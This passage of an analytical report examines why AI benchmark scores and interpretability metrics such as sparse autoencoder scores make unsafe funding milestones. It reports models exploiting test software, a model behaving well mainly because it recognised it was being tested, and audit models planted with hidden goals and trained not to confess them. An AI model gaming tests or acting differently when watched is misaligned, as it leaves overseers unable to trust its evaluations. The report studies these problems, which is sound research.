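Yang and Chen also looked at 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming nobody had tested hidden variants. A milestone of "overtake the model above" would be close to arbitrary on that leaderboard.

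Private testing also benefits developers because each variant collects more of the site's prompts. Singh and colleagues trained a model with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts resembling the site's. When they raised the Arena share of the training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

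### Choosing settings and baselines

The same model can get very different scores depending on its harness, the software that gives it the task and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9%, at lower cost, with a harness that preserved its internal reasoning between requests.

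Many people then compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the earlier model had used the standard harness, and admitted that the outlet had published the same comparison without mentioning this. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement is about 55 points, not 92. That is still a very large gain, so the progress was real but the headline comparison exaggerated it.

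Neither harness is obviously the right one. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that commercial developers tune the harness to each model, so the higher score may be closer to what customers get. ARC Prize preferred a simple harness because it makes a model's weaknesses more visible and comparisons fairer. A milestone of "90% on ARC-AGI-3" would leave the choice of harness to the performer, and the same model could pass with one and fail with the other.

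Changes in test settings can also inflate scores unintentionally. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI increased the amount of text that models could process on its mathematics benchmark tenfold in November 2025, because models kept reaching the limit. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. A team that tested a new method under the higher limit and compared it with an older published score would have had an advantage it might not have noticed.

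### Faults in the grader

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder alternative, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, it withdrew the recommendation in a post dated 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and together identified 249 as broken. Some tests were too strict, as on SWE-bench Verified, but others checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found tests that checked too little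 in 9.4% of all the benchmark's tasks, and the agents found them in 4.1%.

If 200 tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks. On the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points did. Some of those passes may have been good solutions that happened to satisfy an overly strict test. Since strict tests also fail good solutions, it is unclear whether the faults raised or lowered the score overall.

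AI systems can also find such weaknesses themselves. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a report by the evaluation group METR about models that exploited the testing software or visible test cases without completing the intended task. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that these examples don't establish how common the behaviour is. Still, a performer that uses AI agents to improve its score could unknowingly get a gamed result.

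### A fast rise that reflected ability

The score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics benchmark, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, and most of the evidence suggests that this was real progress. The benchmark began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, mostly written by professors and postdoctoral researchers, each with an answer that a computer could check. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes how GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then declared it saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

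There was reason to suspect leakage, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. Epoch AI had kept the other 20 to itself, which made it possible to look for signs of leakage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro had solved were among the hidden ones. Leakage would have produced the opposite pattern. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had access to all the problems but only most of the solutions. There, GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, by 52% to 42%, but neither this difference nor the one on Tier 4 was statistically significant. None of these comparisons covers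 Astra.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. These changes can't explain much of the rise in scores, because even if all 19 problems had been impossible to solve in 2025, the best model that year would have solved less than 10% of the other problems.

When a benchmark checks only the final answer, models can score by using shortcuts, as early models did. AI had solved three problems when Tier 4 came out, but the solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

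The best evidence that a model has the ability a benchmark stands for comes from outside the benchmark. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists results that an internal version of Astra had already produced, including new bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions. The model also wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Nobody knew the answers to these problems, so the model can't have learned them from its training data.

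A high score on Tier 4 is nonetheless weak evidence of how many open problems a model can solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open conjectures and a budget of $300 for each. Astra solved two, a score of 3%. According to Epoch AI (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by the end of October 2026.

### Why a useful benchmark can be an unsafe gate

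Researchers mainly use benchmarks to compare methods and find out where models fail, and they can do both with a flawed test. The ranking of image classifiers held even when their scores fell by more than 11 points. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar when Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But if a funder uses a fixed threshold, an error in the test can change its decision even when every model's rank stays the same.

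A benchmark is therefore unsafe as a funding gate if the performer could have trained on the answers, or if the required improvement is small compared with the score's standard error. It is also unsafe if the threshold is close to the highest score a model can earn from the sound questions alone, or if the grader accepts incomplete work. A safety benchmark's score may also mostly track a model's general capability.

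Funders can deal with some of this by specifying the harness, the computing budget and the baseline in the contract, and by requiring the team to report every variant it tests. Contamination is much harder to undo once the answers are public, though private test sets avoid some of it.

Even with an honest grader and a secret test, a team can meet a milestone through progress made elsewhere. In July 2025, a milestone of 50% on Tier 4 within 18 months would have looked very ambitious. By September 2026, a team could have passed it by buying access to GPT-6 Astra, earning a genuine score without doing any research of its own.

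## Proxy metrics in interpretability and what audits of them found

Interpretability researchers usually can't check their results against correct answers, as they could with a mathematics benchmark, because nobody knows which features a language model uses. They rely on proxy metrics instead, and audits published since 2025 have found serious faults in several common ones. Most of these audits concern the sparse autoencoder (SAE), one of the field's main tools.

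### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers known as activations. In Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the model represents more features than it has numbers and so has to overlap them. An SAE is a small network that tries to pull the features apart:

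1. An encoder multiplies the activations by a table of learned weights and sets most of the results to zero. The output might be 32,768 numbers, known as latents, of which only 50 or 100 are active (not zero).
2. A decoder has a direction for each latent, which is a fixed list of 2,304 numbers. It multiplies each active latent by its direction and adds up the results.
3. Training adjusts both parts so that this sum comes close to the original activations while few latents are active.

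If x stands for the activations and z for the latents, then

z = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂z + b₂

where x̂ is the reconstruction, training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and σ is the step that sets most latents to zero.

Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one feature, such as legal language or faulty code, but nothing in the training checks this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (2025) that it is unclear whether a model even has a set of "true concepts" for an SAE to find.

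### What the usual metrics measure

The two simplest metrics come from training. Sparsity is measured by how many latents are active at once, and reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and their reconstruction. It is easy to improve either at the expense of the other, so researchers look at both. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, DeepMind, 2024) reported a "Pareto improvement" over earlier training methods, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other.

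An SAE can become sparser without its latents becoming more meaningful. Suppose a text about algebra has activations m + a, where m is the direction of a "mathematics" feature and a is the direction of an "algebra" feature. An SAE with a latent for each feature needs two active latents to reconstruct these activations. If the algebra latent's direction is m + a instead, the SAE needs only one and reconstructs them equally well. But the mathematics latent now stays off for texts about algebra, so a researcher who uses it to find mathematical texts will miss them. This fault is known as feature absorption. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes it as one that sparsity encourages.

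Automated explanation scores are meant to measure meaning more directly. One language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of it. Another model uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions, usually averaged over randomly chosen latents.

Smith and colleagues point out that this average can mislead because it gives a latent that is almost never active the same weight as one that is constantly active. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 latents are rare and score 0.9, while the other 100 score 0.6 but account for 80% of all activity. The simple average is 0.87, but the average weighted by activity is 0.66. A team could therefore raise its simple average by adding rare latents that are easy to describe.

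A latent can also have a good description and still fail to activate on much of the text that fits it. Tian and colleagues gave a language model examples of text that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent. Among 1,347 latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9, only 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (about 2%) to a fifth or fewer. But the researchers had to exclude nearly four-fifths of the latents they sampled, some because they activated too rarely to test. SAEs with more latents did worse on average.

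SAEBench, a suite of tests, adds several measures of whether latents are useful for particular jobs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls it the de facto standard for comparing SAEs. Its main tests, apart from automated explanations, are:

- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier to recognise something, such as French text, from only a few latents. The original version uses five datasets, so a score can rise because an SAE happens to suit those five. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113.
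- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to recognise a profession from examples in which, say, all the doctors are men. The test deletes the latents most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The tester chooses how many to delete, and one SAE scored 0.17 with 10 deletions and 0.35 with 500.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the latents that matter most for recognising one profession and measures how much more this harms recognition of that profession than of others. For the same SAE, the score rose from 0.025 with 10 deletions to 0.345 with 500.
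- **RAVEL** tries to change one attribute that a model assigns to a city, such as its country, without changing another, such as its language. A team could do well by separating the attributes on RAVEL's lists and leaving everything else tangled.

Chanin deliberately damaged an SAE to see which scores would fall. In one version, he shuffled the decoder's directions, so that a latent for French text might add the direction for football. Another version had random weights but the same sparsity as the original.

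| SAE | Sparse probing | Explanations | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Sparse probing and explanation scores use only the encoder, so they didn't change when the decoder became useless. The other tests detected the damage. All the scores fell when the weights were random, but a programme manager who saw 74% accuracy on sparse probing could easily mistake a random SAE for a weak but genuine one.

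### Explanation scores for models that have learned nothing

A newly initialised language model has random weights and has learned nothing about language. If an explanation score measures how well an SAE has uncovered what a model learned, the score should be much lower for this model than for a trained one.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on several randomised versions. Some versions had the weights from before training began, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Some of the versions with new weights kept the trained embeddings, which represent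 each input token as a list of numbers.

The researchers also built a control in which the same token got a different random embedding every time it appeared. They then sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model explain them.

The trained and randomised models often had similar scores, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction metrics followed broadly the same pattern. The scores distinguished trained from randomised versions of the smallest models, as earlier researchers had found with a one-layer model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The metric was therefore least informative for the larger models, which are closer to the ones people want to understand.

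The control suggests a reason. A random network still treats the same word in roughly the same way each time, so an SAE can find latents that respond to a single word, and these are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's responses were spread across tokens using entropy, which is zero for a latent that responds to only one token and rises as its responses spread over more. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

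The models therefore differed in a way that the standard scores did not detect. The researchers don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and they regard their entropy measure as preliminary. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, likewise takes the result as evidence that automated explanation, rather than SAEs, is still poor. The distinction matters less to a funder, because reaching a milestone of "90% of latents have accurate explanations" would be weak evidence of progress either way.

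SAEs may have faults of their own, however. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where the researchers knew them all. According to Chanin, they also found that baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on explanation scores, sparse probing and causal editing. Chanin's own random SAE did clearly worse than the trained one, so the comparison seems to depend heavily on how researchers build the random baseline.

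### How much the scores vary by chance

Chanin helped create SAEBench, so he is unlikely to exaggerate its faults. He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), so any difference between runs was noise.

The noise determines how large a difference between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, and a researcher tests each SAE once, then

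smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

where 2.776 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence when an estimate of s comes from five runs.

| Test | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
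| TPP, 50 deletions | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

On sae-probes, a gain of one percentage point is enough to count. On TPP with 50 deletions, a new SAE would have to score nearly twice as much as the old one. Averaging several runs helps, and with five runs of each SAE the formula's multiplier falls from 3.93 to about 1.5. (Chanin puts it at 1.0, which doesn't follow from his formula.)

### Testing the metrics on invented features

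A test can give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing. To find out whether a high score means a better SAE, Chanin needed activations whose true features he knew, so he used an artificial source of activations that he had built with a colleague:

1. It has 16,384 features, each with a random direction. Some are common and most are rare, and many belong to families in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is.
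2. To produce one set of activations, a program decides which features are active and how strongly, then adds up their directions.
3. An SAE trains on these sums without access to the original directions.
4. Afterwards, the researcher matches each latent's direction with a true feature and measures how closely they align. A perfect SAE would score 1.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types, with 4,096 latents each, and checked whether the SAEBench tests ranked them in order of their true quality. He measured the agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

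Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 in most versions of the test, but it stopped being useful at high scores. With 16 latents, almost every SAE recognised single features more than 99% of the time and would have passed a milestone of 99% accuracy, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP's correlation was about zero at the standard setting of 10 deletions. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 deletions but −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score lower at the higher setting. Chanin included a perfect SAE made from the true directions. Even with 10 deletions, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than it on SCR, so a team that chose its methods by SCR could have rejected the perfect SAE.

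These results depend on how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones. Their designers assumed that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, which is also the assumption behind SAEs. If real models work differently, a good score on the artificial data may mean little. Chanin also had to assume which features a small SAE ought to learn, and he chose the 4,096 most common. He couldn't test explanation scores or RAVEL this way because both need real language.

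When Chanin changed how often features in the artificial data were active or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with true quality at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variation included only five trained SAEs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they give little reason to trust SCR on a real model, where the features are unknown.

### Scores that fell during training

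Chanin's third check used a real model again. He trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at intervals. Their scores should have risen as training went on.

Most metrics improved during training, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. SCR fell for two of the four even at the standard setting. Taken literally, these scores would mean further training made the SAEs worse.

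Chanin treats any such decline as a fault in the metric. This is reasonable but not certain, since longer training could improve an SAE's reconstruction while harming something else. The two kinds of evidence also conflict for TPP with 500 deletions. Its scores fell during training on the real model, but on the artificial model they had a correlation of 0.60 with true quality. The correlation was −0.49 when quality was measured by how accurately latents switch on and off. The evidence against SCR is more consistent, because SCR failed both checks with many deletions.

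Researchers mostly compare SAEs that differ only slightly. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and measured how much of the variation in each score came from the variants rather than from chance. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use, two came from sae-probes, and one came from RAVEL.

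Nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, picked a different winner for each seed. That is fewer than the 13 or so (37.5%) expected if every score chose at random. Even so, a researcher who trained each variant once and reported SCR would have had no good reason to trust the winner.

Even among the reliable scores, the best variant depended on which score was used. One variant had the lowest reconstruction error for all three seeds, while another consistently scored best on sae-probes with five latents. A programme manager who required "a better SAE" would have to decide which score mattered, because noise tests can't determine that.

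### From scores to practical tasks

If nobody can check an SAE's features directly, researchers can instead test whether the SAE helps with a task people already want to do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses probing, which means training a classifier to read a property from a model's activations. Companies could use probes to detect harmful requests. An SAE might make probing easier by first sorting the activations into meaningful latents.

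The researchers assembled 113 datasets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between positive and negative examples. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression, a simple classifier.

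They also chose a method for each dataset using one set of examples and scored it on another, so that picking the best of many test results would not favour the SAEs. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved average performance.

With plenty of data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them to the candidates slightly lowered average performance. The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions, so they tried training with as few as two examples, with very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and with up to half of the labels wrong. They also tested eight datasets on examples unlike those in training, such as text in another language. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these cases.

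The results depended heavily on the strength of the baselines. SAEs initially looked promising for finding faults in datasets and for detecting properties spread over several tokens, but improved versions of the simple baselines did equally well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post. It adds that newer SAEs had lower reconstruction error, but that this may be a poor guide to usefulness.

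Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised with new jailbreaks (phrasings meant to get round a model's safety training). A simple linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

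Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations. The SAE had apparently discarded information that mattered for the task, which can happen even when the average reconstruction error is low.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not treat "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case the SAE might be working correctly while the linear probe combines many concepts. The SAE also helped them find misleading differences in formatting between their harmful and harmless examples. They said the probing results alone would not have changed their direction, but similar failures elsewhere persuaded the team to make basic SAE research a lower priority. This study and Kantamneni's are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

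### Google DeepMind's case for pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team generalised this into a different way of doing interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, track progress towards it with a "proxy task" on today's models, and try simple methods first. The team no longer treats complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim.

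In the essay, the team says it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now believes it would have progressed much faster if it had measured success on practical tasks instead of sparsity and reconstruction. It found designs with lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew what a lower error implied or how low it needed to be.

A Google DeepMind essay proposes judging a proxy task by whether success would make you more confident that you had made progress on the real goal, which is an informal version of the likelihood ratio. The essay also warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks. For example, a lie detector that only detects cases where a model explicitly writes that it should lie could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

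One of Google DeepMind's main examples is a set of safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also uses the case to argue for simple methods. Google DeepMind notes that subtracting the direction might have caused the misaligned behaviour rather than revealed it, but doubts this.

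### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can also test understanding more directly with a practical task. They train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret goal, and ask a team or an AI agent to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise with human teams in 2025. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they have a known right answer to score against, which SAE features lack.

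*AuditBench* (2026) extends the method to 56 models with planted behaviours, including some models trained not to confess them. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and the paper measures a tool's value by how much it raises the agent's success rate. Some tools that did well when tested on their own failed to help the agent, a problem that narrower tests had missed.

The most effective tools used other AI models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examine a model's internals could help, but the agent did best with "black-box" tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs.

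How a funder should interpret this depends on its goal. If it wants to find dangerous flaws, it should be happy to pay for better prompts, and a milestone of "find 80% of planted flaws" would be reasonable evidence of progress. The same milestone would be almost no evidence of progress toward understanding how a model works internally, because an agent could find every flaw by asking clever questions without adding to that understanding.

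These tests have weaknesses of their own:

- **Clues from the planting.** In Marks and colleagues' exercise, the teams could search a dataset that included the documents used to plant the goal. Google DeepMind admires the study but observes that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, which might not work on a naturally occurring flaw.
- **Difficulty that depends on the method.** *AuditBench* found that flaws were easier to detect when the researchers had planted them with synthetic documents than with demonstrations of the behaviour. The same tool could pass or fail the 80% milestone depending on how someone had planted the flaws.
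- **Doubtful relevance to natural flaws.** *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures interpretability tools in a similar way, notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefit carries over to behaviour that nobody planted.

The number of models also affects how small an improvement an audit can detect. Suppose an agent investigates each of 56 models once with a tool and once without, and finds about half of the flaws. If the runs are independent, the tool would have to raise the success rate by 18 to 19 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Repeated runs would reduce the noise, but not the uncertainty about whether those 56 flaws are typical.

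### Whether practical tasks penalise basic understanding

Critics of the pragmatic approach object that it replaces one proxy with another. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely sympathetic review, names Goodhart's law as the one risk that affects the whole approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post from 2026, argues that a field can't pursue both understanding and practical scores, because the pursuit of scores will displace the pursuit of understanding.

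Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, makes the most developed case for still pursuing full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time instead of using a proper debugger, which could reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and that people who know why a method works can better tell when it will stop working.

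One metric Gao proposes tests whether a model still performs as well when its activations are replaced with ones predicted from the written explanations. This test would be much harder to pass with vague or incomplete explanations. But he says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics anyone can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

A metric on which everyone scores zero is a poor milestone, however valid it is. Gao's own evidence of progress comes from a weaker measure, the size of the circuit (the set of components) needed to explain a behaviour. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain a simple behaviour. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trains new models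 designed to be easier to interpret.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that full understanding is possible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that Gao's position is close to the pragmatic one if he would settle for more robust answers. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* similarly argues that each side is right about something important but is missing something.

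Some evidence suggests that early targets can get in the way of discovery. Google DeepMind reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal, and a go/no-go review after six weeks might well have stopped the project. They then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and this suggested practical tests. Google DeepMind relays the view that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with those tests.

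One project can't show how often this happens, and Google DeepMind suggests that Lindsey's team benefited from unusually good judgement and early access to new models. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected research and that some of the field should pursue it. It disagrees about how much, because it thinks researchers already prefer this kind of work.

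The 2026 results partly support both sides. *AuditBench* supports the case for practical tests, because the agent exposed weaknesses in tools that had looked good in isolation. But a funder who followed its rankings would mostly pay for better prompting, which is what defenders of basic research fear. Chanin's audit undermines two popular scores but identifies a fairly reliable one, sae-probes, and he believes the field can build better benchmarks.

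### Honest work with a poor metric

These studies contain little evidence that anyone gamed a metric deliberately, though they tested the metrics rather than the conduct of the people who used them. Several of the researchers also published results that made their own earlier work look less valuable.

A team can still report an improvement that isn't real without doing anything it considers dishonest, because a researcher who finds one good result among many may sincerely believe it is the one that matters. Suppose a new SAE is no better than the old one, and a team compares them on 34 scores. If each score has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain by luck, and the scores are independent, the chance of at least one such gain is about 58%. SAEBench scores overlap, so the real figure would be lower.

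Researchers can also drift toward metrics that make their results look better. Gao complains that stricter metrics create an incentive problem, because nobody wants to do more rigorous work for results that look no more impressive than before. He thinks the field should value rigour more highly.

If a funder in 2024 had set a milestone of reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at a fixed sparsity, DeepMind's researchers could probably have met it. By their own account, they would still have learned little about whether SAEs could make a model understandable. Penalties for misreporting would not have helped, because the numbers were accurate.

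## How a milestone becomes arbitrary

A team can do honest work, report it accurately and pass its review while the funder learns almost nothing about progress. This happens when nobody knows how the milestone's threshold relates to the goal, when the team meets the threshold because of other people's progress, or when the goal changes before the review.

### Thresholds with no theory behind them

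ARPA-E could derive its battery target from the distance people want to drive, because engineers already knew how range depends on energy and weight. Scientists once had no such theory for temperature. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they came to measure it anyway.

A thermometer maker sees a column of liquid and has to infer the temperature from its height. That requires a rule:

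temperature = f(height of the column)

To test a rule, the maker would heat the thermometer to several known temperatures and record the height at each. But the maker would already need a working thermometer to know those temperatures. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "relating to laws").

Makers got round the problem by marking the column's height in freezing and boiling water, calling these points 0 and 100, and dividing the space between them evenly. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces Chang's comparison of three liquids:

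| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set them that way. Suppose an 18th-century funder had offered money for an incubator that stayed above 45 degrees. An incubator measured at 50 degrees with the mercury thermometer would have passed, but the same incubator would have failed with either of the others. The funder would have had no sure way to decide which thermometer was right.

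In the 1770s the Swiss naturalist Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperature. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

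In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault reasoned that two thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other, whatever the true temperature is. Mercury thermometers disagreed at high temperatures because different kinds of glass expand differently. Air thermometers agreed much better, so Regnault could prefer air to mercury without knowing the true temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature independently of any particular substance, and physicists used his definition to make small corrections to gas thermometers.

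Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, in an episode with Chang, summarises it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it. The earliest instruments had no numbers, and people trusted them because they roughly matched the sense of touch. Later, people trusted the instruments over touch, for example when the same lukewarm water felt warm to one hand and cold to the other.

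This history suggests that a funder can rely on comparisons before it can rely on thresholds. The three liquids give different numbers, but they put any two baths in the same order from cooler to hotter, except just above freezing, where water shrinks as it warms. "Hotter than last year's furnace" would therefore have been a sound milestone long before "above 45 degrees" was.

It also suggests that committing to a number early can make it harder to correct. If a five-year contract had specified alcohol thermometers, a better thermometer might have turned some passes into fails, and the teams that had passed would have had a reason to resist it. Early numbers are still useful, since Regnault needed them to discover that mercury thermometers disagreed. They become a problem when a team's funding depends on one number before anybody has made such comparisons.

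The analogy may be too encouraging, because temperature turned out to be a single quantity and nobody knows whether "understanding a model" is one. Interpretability researchers also have few reference points like the freezing and boiling points of water. The models with planted flaws come closest, but two tools that both find every planted flaw could still give different results on ordinary models, much as mercury and water thermometers that match at 0 and 100°C give different readings at 50°C.

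Thresholds in AI safety have a similar weakness. A developer might promise that its chatbot will refuse 95% of harmful requests, but the number has little meaning without some idea of how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues propose this estimate:

harmful requests answered = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests that are of this kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a collection of real chatbot conversations to estimate how common each kind of request is. Per 100,000 requests of all kinds, their formula gives:

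| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Requests made | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

(Yu and colleagues print 1,150 and 120 for the last two results, which don't follow from their formula.)

Raising the refusal rate to 95% would prevent about 114 answers about violence and about 605 about sexual content. Preventing the answers about violence may still matter more because the harm could be worse. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for their levels. Without an estimate of severity, a funder can't derive 95% or any other threshold from an acceptable amount of harm.

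### Passes that come from outside the project

AI safety researchers usually work with models that other people keep improving. A safety score may therefore rise because the latest model is more capable in general, even if the safety research has achieved nothing.

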